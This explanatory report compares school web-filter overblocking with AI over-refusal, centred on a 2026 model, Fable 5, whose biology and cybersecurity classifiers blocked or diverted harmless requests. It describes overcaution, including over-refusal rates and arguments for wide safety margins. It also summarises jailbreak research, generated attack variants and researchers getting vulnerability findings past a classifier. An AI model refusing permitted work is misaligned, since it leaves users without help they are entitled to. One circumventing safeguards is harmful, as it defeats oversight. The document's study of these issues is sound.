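# Measuring overblocking as AI refusal categories expand

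## How web filters and AI safeguards decide what to block

Overblocking happens when a filter blocks, refuses or diverts something that the people who wrote its rules did not mean to stop. Web filters have done it since the 1990s, and AI systems now do it when they turn down a harmless request (over-refusal) or pass it to a weaker model. Both use harm categories, which are named classes of content or requests to block, such as pornography or offensive cybersecurity. Underblocking is the opposite error, in which the filter lets through something its rules should have caught.

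Web filters and AI safeguards can block harmless requests that are close to a harm category, such as pornography or weapon-building. In Missouri, the Rockwood School District's web filter blocks sex education websites and shows students a notice citing a federal law about obscene and harmful images, according to The Markup's *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024), an investigation based on records from 16 school districts. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a model, Claude Fable 5, that blocked almost all biology questions, so someone who asked it to explain a lab result could get an answer from a less capable model instead. Anthropic narrowed the block two months later and wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the breadth had been deliberate.

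### The parts of a web filter

Most American schools have a filter because of the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), which Congress passed in 2000. It requires schools that want federally subsidised internet access to keep students from seeing obscene or harmful images, especially pornography, and lets the Federal Communications Commission refuse the subsidy to districts that don't comply. The Markup (2024) noted that this was in effect a mandate. The law sets no penalty for filtering too much.

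Virtually all districts buy filters from companies that sort the web into categories and treat the contents of each category as proprietary. *A Critique of Filtering* (Haselton, 2002) described how sites got onto such lists in the early years. Bennett Haselton ran Peacefire, a site critical of blocking software, and was open about his bias against such software. Some programs looked for keywords in a page's address or text, others checked the address against a built-in list, and most did some of both. Keyword matching produced errors. Cyber Patrol, a popular product, blocked the page of a man called Frank because its list of dirty phrases included "ank", apparently a fragment of "spanking". The built-in lists were supposed to be better, since someone had in theory checked every entry. Haselton found so many plumbers and hardware shops on them that he concluded nobody had, and he guessed that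 an employee had written a program to add sites automatically.

The customer then chooses which categories to block, though the category names can be misleading. Securly, a filter used in more than 20,000 schools, has a "sexual content" category that covers sexual health and LGBTQ+ advocacy sites but not pornography. Seattle's schools use Securly and do not block that category, according to The Markup's *How We Investigated Web Censorship in Schools*. Rockwood uses a different product, ContentKeeper, and blocks its "human sexuality" category. Officials in Manatee County, Florida, block any category without an explicit educational purpose. Districts then use custom categories to unblock particular sites case by case.

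The last factor is the strictness setting, which depends on the user. Districts usually have separate settings for students, staff and guests, and some also have separate settings for elementary, middle and high schools. When reporters asked why the records showed blocks on cdc.gov and merriam-webster.com, technology staff in Rockwood and Manatee said those sites were blocked only for guests. Guests may well include students from other schools, such as someone doing homework during a debate tournament.

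These layers affect what counts as an error. Suppose the vendor labels a sex education site "sex education", and the district has chosen to block that category. The block is correct by the district's rule, but it is overblocking by the purpose of CIPA, because the site hosts no obscene images. Anyone who measures overblocking therefore has to say first which rule they are using. Scope creep, which is growth in what a category blocks beyond the harm it was written to prevent, shows up in the difference between the district's rule and CIPA's purpose.

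The 16 school districts in The Markup's records logged more than 1.9 billion blocks in a month. Thirteen of them shared category labels, and in none of the 13 was "porn" or "nudity" among the ten most-blocked categories; games and social media led. These figures are weaker evidence of error than they appear, because the total includes ads and other fragments of pages, and districts that block games generally intend to. The records show that filters now block a great deal that CIPA does not require, but not what share of those blocks are mistaken.

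### The parts of an AI safeguard

AI safeguards have similar layers, but one company controls nearly all of them. The top layer is a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the product. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* links the model's blocks to that policy and to the terms of service.

A policy for customers is too coarse for a machine to apply to millions of messages, so the company writes more detailed rules underneath it. Anthropic calls its rules for biology a "constitution". For cybersecurity, Anthropic published a list with four tiers:

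| Tier | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block, until the company can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
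| Benign use | Debugging, patching, translating code into more secure languages | Allow |

"Dual-use" means useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. A penetration tester, for instance, has a client's permission to break into its network and find weak points, but uses much the same methods as a thief.

The safety classifier, a smaller automated system, applies these rules by reading requests and answers and deciding whether they fall into a harm category. To revise the biology classifier, Anthropic rewrote the constitution, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised text, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use material. The product runs the trained classifier, whose decisions can differ from what the constitution says.

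On the day Fable 5 came out, Rob Patro, who maintains the widely used genomics program salmon, asked the model to help rewrite the program from C++ into Rust, a language designed to prevent common memory errors. Patro (2026) recounts in *Fable is not a useful model* that the system immediately flagged the request on safety grounds and offered to send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Translating code into a more secure language is on the benign list that Anthropic published some weeks later.

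Text the user never typed can also trigger a classifier. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory.

Besides using a classifier, developers train the model itself to decline dangerous requests. OpenAI combines trained refusals in its GPT-6 Astra model with other protections against misuse and monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the company trained Astra so that it can refuse more cautiously, and on more dual-use topics, when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk. This is the closest AI equivalent to the guest setting on a school filter, because the same request can get a different answer depending on who sends it.

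The response to a flag also varies. A fallback sends the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. When a Fable 5 request falls back, the user sees a notice, the reply is labelled with the name of the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the original request is still in the conversation and can set off the classifier again. Software developers using Anthropic's programming interface get no fallback unless they set one up, and without one the same flag results in a refusal. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a safeguard, invisible to users, on the development of advanced language models, then apologised and made it visible. An outsider counting blocks before that change would have missed the safeguard's interventions.

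*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that on Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it answered itself and 17.6 percent of those its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The gap is only a loose estimate of what users lose when a weaker model answers, because the diverted tasks were different and perhaps harder. For an everyday health question, the weaker model may do just as well.

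### The safety margin

Overblocking can be accidental or deliberate. AI companies call the deliberate part a "safety margin". It consists of requests that the developer considers very likely harmless but blocks anyway, so that fewer harmful ones get through.

Requests can be placed on a line from plainly benign on the left to plainly dangerous on the right. The classifier blocks everything to the right of a boundary on that line. With a perfect classifier, the boundary could sit exactly where the acceptable requests end. Real classifiers misjudge requests near the boundary, so the developer shifts it left by a margin, which blocks some harmless requests too. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had made the model's cybersecurity margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

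A margin catches more harmful requests and also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get around a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks are weak and push only one kind of request past the boundary. If the boundary sits well inside harmless territory, an attacker who gets slightly past it still finds only harmless material. Anthropic also argues that the realistic alternative to a wide biology margin was to hold the model back for weeks or months, which would have hurt every user.

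Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards came into play in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but that average doesn't show which users are affected. The figure is reassuring for someone who uses the model to write marketing copy, but all of a biologist's sessions might be among the 5 percent.

This report counts blocks inside the margin as overblocking even though they are deliberate, and Anthropic also classes them as false positives. After the August update, Fable 5 still sends dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Anthropic does not count these blocks as mistakes because its written rules cover those subjects, though a vaccine researcher may disagree. A company could therefore lower its false positive count without unblocking any requests, by widening its written rules to cover what the classifier already blocks.

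### What "the category grew" can mean

A student at Rockwood told The Markup that filtering became more restrictive when the district started using ContentKeeper. She had no way to know why. The new vendor's categories might have been broader, the district might have chosen to block more of them, or the settings for her age group might have been stricter. Users who complain about AI systems often can't identify the cause either, so it helps to separate three explanations.

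The written definition may have changed. Anthropic had long used classifiers to block a narrow set of requests about biological weapons. With Fable 5 it extended the block to most of biology and chemistry, reasoning that well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research and that models had become better at real scientific work. Definitions can also shrink, as when the next version, Fable 5.1, let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Where a company publishes its rules, anyone can detect such changes by comparing the old and new text.

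The threshold may also have moved while the definition stayed the same. Anthropic lists debugging as benign, but it says the classifier it trained in June 2026, after researchers reported a way around the old one, flags harmless coding and debugging more often. The list does not show this change. A wider margin does not always mean more wrongful blocks overall. Anthropic chose a wider cybersecurity margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, but still reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. This can happen if the classifier has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or if the rule now covers less.

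The remaining possibility is that people began asking different questions. Fable 5's safeguards were rarely triggered across all sessions, but in independent tests that triggered them, the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18 percent to 55.56 percent. Because the share of blocked requests depends on what people ask, it would rise if a university signed up its biology department, even with no change in the rules or the classifier.

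In practice, more than one explanation can apply to the same change. Anthropic's August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's testing. The update both rewrote the rules and moved the boundary, so the figure doesn't show how much each contributed. The figure also covers all biology fallbacks, including justified ones, so it doesn't measure how much overblocking fell.

### Where the comparison with web filters is weak

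Web pages mostly stay at the same address, so two people can open the same page, and a critic can test a filter by running a long list of addresses through it. Haselton tested 1,000 domain names this way, and in 1997 wrote a program that decrypted and printed the list inside one filter, CYBERSitter. An AI system has no such list. Each request is new, and a small change in wording may change whether the system refuses it.

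School filters also judge typed words, so the contrast is not absolute. *Inside America's School Internet Censorship Machine* reported that the GoGuardian filter in Albuquerque blocked an eighth grader's search for "suicide prevention" and a sixth grader's search for "black man". Those blocks look much like over-refusals. But a short search phrase is easier to repeat and check than a long conversation with several files attached.

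The stakes differ as well. A student whose page is blocked gets nothing, while an AI user whose request triggers a fallback still gets an answer from a weaker model. When a school filter misses something, a child is exposed to pornography, whereas the harm Anthropic says it fears from a missed request is a biological weapon. A rate of wrongful blocks that would be indefensible in a school library might be tolerable in a virology classifier, or at least the argument would have to be different.

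The hardest difference to account for is that the purpose of an AI request can be hidden. A page about aluminium siding is not pornography, whoever opens it, but a hired tester and a thief may ask for an exploit in identical words. Anthropic says the two cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Biology has the same ambiguity. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Even with the full text of such a request, a reviewer may be unable to tell whether blocking it was wrongful. Anthropic has responded by checking the person instead. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a public model that kept its biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields could apply for access to Mythos, the same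 underlying model.

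## How one flagged item leads to many blocked ones

Developers build a filter from a small number of flagged items, called seeds, and use each one to find or generate more. A seed might be one pornographic site, or one prompt that got a chatbot to help with a weapon. Filters need this expansion because one that blocked only items people had already reported would miss most of what it should block. But the people who flagged a seed never look at most of the items blocked because of it, and some of those items are harmless.

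### How vendors built their block lists

Filter vendors keep their methods secret, but a lawsuit made some of them public. In American Library Association v. United States, libraries, library users and website publishers challenged the part of the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) that applies to public libraries, and representatives of three filter companies had to testify. *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) Ruling* (2002), from the United States District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, explains how the companies worked, relying largely on Geoffrey Nunberg, an expert witness on automated classification. The Supreme Court upheld the law a year later, but the trial court's account of the technology is still useful.

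The companies' lists held between 200,000 and 600,000 addresses, when the web had about two billion pages and was growing by 1.5 million a day. Vendors found candidates by typing keywords into search engines, going through directories of sexually explicit sites, checking newly registered domain names, buying lists from other firms and searching their customers' access logs. Software then followed links from the pages they found, usually a few levels deep.

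Following links turns up fewer new sites over time, because pages on a subject tend to link to one another and the software keeps arriving at sites it already has. In the court's example, the links from 1,000 sites lead to 500 new adult sites, while the links from another 1,000 lead to only 250.

Vendors still had to sort the pages they harvested. Some began with software that looked for keywords or weighted features of the text. It learned the weights from pages people had already classified, which makes it an early relative of today's safety classifiers. Human reviewers came next, but each company had only eight to a few dozen. At one company, 10,000 to 30,000 pages entered the queue each day, and software sorted 2 or 3 percent of them without human help. The court didn't give that company's staff numbers, but if 24 people had shared 20,000 pages, each would have had about 35 seconds per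 page over an eight-hour day. That speed makes it less surprising that Haselton found plumbers and hardware shops on block lists.

The court expected reviewers to make mistakes out of boredom and out of a wish to "err on the side of caution". Caution matters more for overblocking because it makes reviewers block more. A cautious reviewer blocks a page that might offend some customers even if it fits none of the company's categories.

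### From one page to a whole site

A site may have thousands of pages under one main address, so vendors saved time by concentrating on labelling the main address and giving every page below it the same label. The court called this "inheritance". All the companies that testified put the whole Playboy site, including its interviews with politicians, in a sexual category. One section's content could also determine the label for the whole site. N2H2, which made the Bess filter, put every page of the news and culture magazine Salon.com under "Sex, Profanity" because the magazine ran a regular column about sex.

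Hundreds of thousands of unrelated sites can share one IP address, so a vendor that blocks the address because of one site also blocks the rest. Vendors also often blocked translation services and search engines' stored copies of pages outright, although the vast majority of the stored copies matched no category.

Inheritance is a worse source of error than harvesting. Reviewers usually at least glanced at harvested pages, whereas inheritance covers pages that no reviewer has opened, including ones the site hasn't published yet. Most vendors had no schedule for checking old entries because they gave priority to new sites. The District Court found that if a blocked site closed and its IP address passed to a different owner, the new owner would probably stay blocked until somebody complained.

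### Writing variants of a flagged prompt

An AI developer has no links to follow from one harmful prompt to the next, so it can instead have a language model write similar prompts, then train a classifier on them. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works when the developer starts with very few example prompts. The models protected in the study, including GPT-4o, are now old, but the procedure is a clear example of how a few flagged prompts can be expanded into many.

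Researchers took one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model wrote 1,000 variants of each example, keeping its style but asking for other harmful things. The researchers mixed these 5,000 or 6,000 prompts with an equal number of harmless ones from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and retrained a small classifier on the mixture. They adjusted its threshold so that it would refuse the same share of the training prompts as before.

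The retrained classifier cut the success rate of the same six strategies by 99.6 percent on average. It also cut the success rate of altered versions that were not in its training data by 93.6 percent. The second result matters more for overblocking, because it shows that the classifier had learned a general pattern from the examples and blocked requests that nobody had flagged and no model had generated for it. Developers want this when the new requests are attacks, but the classifier also blocks harmless requests that fit the pattern.

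Much of the protection came from the variants. When the researchers repeated the original examples instead of generating new ones, attacks still succeeded about 12 percent of the time across both kinds of test. With the full 1,000 variants per strategy, attacks succeeded about 1.3 percent of the time. A developer therefore has good reason to generate as many variants as it can.

Peng and colleagues tested five defences, and all of them made the system refuse more harmless WildChat prompts. The retrained classifier added the fewest refusals. The researchers charted the rates without stating percentages in the text, and described the increase as acceptable. That judgement is probably too generous, because harmless WildChat prompts were in both the training data and the test, which Peng and colleagues acknowledged might partly explain the result. Software had also removed inappropriate material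 from WildChat, so the test included few of the borderline requests most likely to be overblocked.

Some variants had also drifted from the harm they were supposed to represent. One was meant to ask for a bomb made from household items, but the model wrote a request for a household device that could warn a community in an emergency. The text around that request still looked like an attack, and blocking the whole prompt might be right, but the label "harmful" also covered the part about emergency warnings. The training set contained about 1,000 variants per strategy, as many as the model had generated, so it seems nobody removed the failures.

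### Starting from a written rule

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic that starts from a rule instead of a flagged prompt. The researchers listed harmful topics, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as high-school chemistry. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers on each topic, and software translated and rephrased them to produce more. The researchers then trained one classifier to check what users ask and another to check answers as the model writes them. A single line in the rules can produce a great deal of training data this way, even if it is badly worded.

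The harmless list for a chemical weapons classifier covered cooking, soap, fireworks and wastewater treatment, all of which involve chemistry. It also included crimes unrelated to chemical weapons, such as counterfeiting money. The company may well want to block those too, but the examples trained this classifier to stay within its category. At the same false positive rate, adding the harmless list improved the classifier's ability to catch attacks by more than 40 percent.

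A classifier can also block too much because of the model it was trained from. The researchers got worse results when they started from a model that already had safety training. Their likely explanation was that such a model may treat all discussion of explosives as harmful, while the rule covered only explosives in chemical weapons.

The method also included a loop in which a language model invented attacks, and the successful ones went into a pool from which later rounds could take examples. When the researchers trained classifiers on every attack that passed their first test of success, the classifiers refused too many harmless prompts. Many of these attacks had produced something harmful without answering the question asked, so training on them added noise. The researchers then kept only attacks whose answers overlapped with those of an unguarded model. They could also add about as many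 harmless questions on dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. They left all of these questions out of the chemical-weapons version, where they were too close to the harmful categories.

The share of real traffic that these systems refused has fallen a long way:

| System | Subject of the rules | Measured on | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Claude.ai traffic | About 44% |
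| 2025 improved version | The same | Claude.ai traffic | About 1.74% |
| 2025 chemical version | Chemical weapons only | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points more than without the classifiers |
| 2026 production version | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, December 2025 | 0.05% |

The researchers prioritized catching attacks in the prototype. For the improved version, they expanded the harmless list, reset the thresholds and made the training data more varied. The drop in refusals from 44 percent reflects all three changes together, so any one of them could have produced much of it. The 0.38 points in the third row come to about 19 conversations.

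The 2025 chemical classifiers blocked 3.4 percent of chemistry questions from WildChat beyond those the model itself refused, about nine times the increase on general traffic. The false positive rate was 26.05 percent on graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA, against 1.50 percent on chemistry questions from MMLU, a more basic exam set. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers made fewer of these errors, and concluded that the classifier often lacked the chemistry knowledge to distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones.

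The newest row of the table comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a two-stage system. A detector that uses very little compute monitored every exchange and sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to a more capable classifier. The full system flagged 0.05 percent of traffic, or roughly one in every 110 exchanges the detector sent on. If the detector had made the final decision at that setting, the refusal rate would have been about a hundred times as high.

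Comparing the 0.05 percent with the earlier 0.38 percent overstates the progress. One is a share of queries and the other a share of conversations, and they come from different models in different years. Cunningham and colleagues also reported figures for three other designs, which are a fairer comparison. The older design refused 0.073 percent of production traffic, and two intermediate designs refused 0.038 and 0.036 percent. The production version therefore refused slightly more than the intermediate ones, but it resisted attacks better and cost much less to run.

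All these systems had a fairly narrow purpose. Even counting justified refusals, their refusal rates are far below Fable 5's launch figure of under 5 percent of sessions. The numbers aren't directly comparable because a session contains many queries, but the breadth of Fable 5's rules is still the obvious reason for much of the gap.

### The Fable 5 cybersecurity episode

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, its less restricted counterpart for trusted partners. In the month before, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic designed the resulting classifier to block offensive tasks in general, including reconnaissance, moving from one machine to another inside a network, and developing exploits. SC Media, quoting the model's system card, reported that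 the training data included "violative cyber exchanges" and attacks from automated red-teamers, AI systems that look for ways past a safeguard.

Security professionals complained within days. *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage, quoted Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team as saying that the model refused tasks as harmless as reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security veteran, said that asking for secure code was enough to get a user moved to the weaker model, and guessed that the system was reacting to keywords. Two researchers' experiences can't establish a rate of overblocking, but neither example seems to involve the harm the safeguard was meant to prevent.

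Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities despite the classifier. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report reached the US government. Fortune (2026) described several calls in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told senior officials that the problem was narrow. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic then got 90 minutes to pull the model and hadn't previously been told of a national security threat.

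On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

Outside observers did not all side with the government on the Amazon report. Anthropic shared the report with Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security. She told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the researchers had found the vulnerabilities by asking what ordinary defenders would ask, and that defenders need every AI model to be able to help in this way.

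Anthropic later tested how much the reported behaviour depended on Fable 5. It found that several weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also named eight models, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, that could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the result fits with what Moussouris said. The company concluded that the behaviour was a borderline case inside its safety margin and involved only routine defensive work.

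Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway, in close cooperation with the government. The new version blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The government lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day, after 19 days offline. Anthropic says the new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging more often, but it gave no number, so the increase could be anything from slight to a doubling. The Russian journalist Antipov (2026), in *Ждали прорыва — получили цензуру. «Восставшая из пепла» Claude Fable 5 разочаровала пользователей*, reported on July 4 that the restored model was blocking programmers' requests that posed no real threat. Users had said much the same in June, so Anthropic's statement is better evidence than this report that the problem had grown.

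The wider block probably didn't prevent much harm. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's own tests. Under the tiers Anthropic published after the relaunch, finding such flaws is low-risk dual use, which the company doesn't consider highly concerning. Anthropic also published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which puts any technique that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools in the lowest band. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the Amazon report would belong at or near the bottom of that scale.

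There are arguments for the new classifier too. A technique that reaches harmless material today may reach something worse after more work, and a developer can't be sure where it stops. The order had also taken Fable 5 away from every user, including the programmers whom the new classifier now inconveniences. If retraining was necessary to get the model back, most of them were better off with it. That defence depends on the government's demand, however, and would apply equally if the demand had been mistaken. Growth of this kind is hard to resist because one missed request left Anthropic without its newest product for almost three weeks, while a wrongly flagged debugging request gives one user a worse answer.

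### When blocked items produce new seeds

In June, one report led to one retraining. The expansion could go much further if the items it produces become seeds themselves. A small illustrative model shows when that happens. Its numbers don't describe any company's system.

Suppose each seed yields k variants, and a share s of those variants become new seeds without anyone reviewing them. Each seed then leads to k × s new seeds in the next round. If that product is below 1, the process dies out. Above 1, it keeps growing. With 50 variants per seed, a small difference in s decides which:

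| Rounds completed | Total variants from one seed, s = 0.01 | Total variants from one seed, s = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 75 | 125 |
| 5 | 97 | 659 |
| 10 | 100 | 5,667 |

In the middle column, each seed leads to half a new seed on average, and the total never passes 100. In the right-hand column, each seed leads to one and a half new seeds on average. A developer who checked only the first round would see no difference between the two.

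The number of new variants grows each round if s, the share of variants that become seeds, is above 1/k, where k is the number of variants generated per seed. That threshold is 2 percent when k is 50 and 0.1 percent when k is 1,000, as in Rapid Response. Peng and colleagues never used their variants as seeds, so s was zero and the expansion stopped after one round.

The model doesn't account for overlap. Later variants will often repeat earlier ones, much as a vendor's software kept finding the same adult sites, so actual growth is slower. But a language model can keep rewording a request indefinitely, whereas the web has a limited number of adult sites.

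It also counts everything blocked, rightly or wrongly. Whether the growth causes overblocking depends on how far the variants drift from the original harmful meaning. If 95 percent of the variants of harmful items are also harmful, and variants of harmless items never are, 77 percent are still harmful after five generations and 60 percent after ten. Drift can also happen in a single step, as it did with the request for an emergency warning device.

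Human review lowers s by rejecting candidates before they become seeds. At s = 0.03 and k = 50, reviewers would need to reject more than a third of the candidates to stop the growth. If they read only half, they would need to reject more than two thirds of those. This works only if reviewers are willing to reject that many. The web vendors had human reviewers, but hurried people who err on the side of caution approve most candidates.

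Harmless training examples act earlier. The classifier learns from them where the category ends, so it flags fewer near misses, and fewer can become seeds. Sharma and colleagues found in early experiments that they could reduce false positives by noting which harmless topics a classifier refused too often, adding those topics to the harmless list and retraining. This is also a loop, but it narrows the category. Anthropic did something similar in August 2026 when it wrote detailed exceptions for benign biology into its rules.

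The criterion for new seeds also matters. In Anthropic's 2025 attack pool, a variant became a seed only if it got past the target system. As the classifier improves, fewer variants succeed, so the supply of seeds shrinks even if no one reviews them. A developer could instead retrain a classifier on the requests that its previous version blocked. Each wrongful block could then become a training example that leads to more wrongful blocks, and improving the classifier would not reduce the supply of seeds.

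### What is not publicly known

The public doesn't know whether any large AI laboratory runs that second kind of loop. Anthropic's "violative cyber exchanges" could be real users' conversations, staff tests or synthetic text, and outsiders can't tell from the phrase who decided that they were violations. The loop is open if people read and labelled each one, but closed if an earlier classifier picked them and nobody checked.

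The published research leaves the same gap. Sharma and colleagues got their harmless examples from outside contractors rather than real traffic, and they withheld some details of the method for security reasons. Their attack pool shows that generated attacks could prompt further attacks in 2025, but it doesn't establish that the systems protecting Fable 5 a year later worked the same way, or how many of the new examples a person read.

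Anthropic has described some human checks on the seeds and the rules. It invites security researchers to submit suspected jailbreaks for review, and it asked outside experts to comment on its biology rules. It hasn't said how much review the generated variants get, and that step determines s in the growth model.

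## How written categories and human judgement widen

Human review of flagged items can slow a filter's automated expansion, but a reviewer's standard may shift during the work. The people who write the rules can also add new subjects to them. Either change widens a harm category even if no software generates new examples.

### Borderline cases when clear ones become rare

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue. The students judged whether each dot was blue. Half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout for one group, while that share fell in steps from 50 percent to 6 percent for the other. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgements had barely changed.

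The researchers then repeated the experiment with harder judgements:

| Question | Participants | Trials | Share of clear cases, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this dot blue? | 21 | 1,000 | 50% to 6% |
| Is this person a threat? (computer-generated faces) | 48 | 800 | 50% to 6% |
| Should researchers be allowed to run this study? | 84 | 240 | 33.3% to about 4% |

As threatening faces became rarer, participants saw more neutral faces as threatening. Likewise, as unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones, such as a plan to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would cause itching.

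The shift still occurred when the researchers told participants in the dot experiment that blue dots would become less common. In another version, they asked some participants to judge consistently and offered others $10 if they were among the five most consistent. The estimated shift was smaller in the group offered money, but still clear. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, participants' idea of blue narrowed.

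Of these tasks, judging research proposals is the most like reviewing requests for an AI company, because participants read a short text and approved or rejected it. If a safeguard drives attackers away, reviewers will see fewer plainly dangerous requests and may start to reject borderline ones they would once have approved. But the participants were students who had no written definition of "unethical", whereas a company's reviewers have rules to consult. Levari and colleagues also pointed out that there is no objectively correct answer to a question like "Is this dot blue?" Their experiments show that people became inconsistent, but not whether the earlier or the later standard was better.

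### What feedback does

*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, describes two experiments that reproduced the basic effect with coloured stimuli. But older research on airport baggage screening and medical scans had found the opposite, that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tested whether feedback could explain the contradiction.

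The researchers cut the share of blue dots from 50 to 10 percent and analysed the answers of 51 people, who each did the task both with and without being told after every dot whether they were right. As blue became rare, people called more dots blue when they had no feedback, but fewer when they had it. The researchers suggest that people keep track of both how often they say "yes" and what errors they make. Someone who notices that they are saying "yes" less often may loosen their standard to compensate. Someone who learns of their errors will find that a growing share of them are false alarms, and will tighten their standard.

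A second experiment used rounded and bumpy shapes. People who started with feedback did not widen the category when the feedback stopped. This suggests that correcting reviewers at the start might have some lasting effect, although each session had only 600 trials.

Data labelling companies often mix test items with known answers into the work, and the choice of test items can change labellers' standards. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment in which 290 people on a medical labelling platform looked for cancerous white blood cells. These cells made up 20 percent of the unlabelled images. When 20 percent of the test images were also cancerous, labellers who gave yes-or-no answers missed more than a third of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged only 10 to 15 percent of the healthy ones. When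 half the test images were cancerous, they missed fewer cancerous cells but wrongly flagged more healthy ones. Image classifiers trained on the labels showed the same pattern.

Reviewers therefore do not always widen a category when its instances become rare. Labellers who get feedback may underblock instead. But a company that fills its test items with harmful requests to keep reviewers alert should expect them to flag more harmless requests too.

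Extreme examples may help keep a standard stable. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), review a theory that people judge an item by how it ranks among the items they have seen recently. They cite a 2022 experiment by Levari in which the shift in people's judgements shrank or disappeared when more extreme examples of the rare category appeared at the same time. They also cite studies where people's standards for body size shifted when they judged women but not men, so the effect may depend on what people already believe about a subject.

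Developers also use models to apply written categories, and these models have different biases from people. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on a stream in which one category became rare. The network was biased towards the common category, correctly identifying all the common items but only 61 percent of the rare ones. Training a network to make as few errors as possible does not push it to expand a category just because that category is rare.

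A model can still start out with too broad a category. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, asked three open models to judge sentences one at a time. Llama 3 called 71 percent of the sentences in a hate speech collection hateful, when the true figure was 38 percent. In a collection of comments where 11 percent were toxic, it flagged 37 percent, even though its instructions for toxic comments told it to answer "no" if unsure. When given many sentences together, it flagged a share closer to the true one. All three models are old and small, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But a company that used a similar model to label its training data would start with a category much wider than the written one.

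### Concept creep

The psychologist Nick Haslam has described a slower widening, over decades and across a whole culture. His *Concept Creep* (2016) argued that psychology's ideas of harm had spread downward to milder cases and outward to new kinds of cases.

*Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (2021) uses bullying as an example. In the 1970s, researchers used the word for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and directed at someone with less power. The concept then spread outward to workplaces, shunning and online behaviour, and downward to acts that were unintentional, happened only once, or targeted someone of equal or greater power. Haslam suggested that a fall in violence might be one cause, because milder threats could then replace severe ones within the same concept. This resembles what happened with the dots, but over a far longer period.

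A search of about 800,000 abstracts of psychology articles published between 1970 and 2018 found that words such as "bullying", "trauma" and "prejudice" became more frequent, and that some of the concepts became broader. Psychiatric diagnosis is a partial exception. Researchers pooled studies in which clinicians had diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the American diagnostic manual. They found no general loosening of the criteria, although some diagnoses, including autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, had expanded. Critics had complained for years that the manual was turning ordinary life into illness. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* suggests that new disorders may have contributed more to psychiatry's expansion than looser criteria for old ones.

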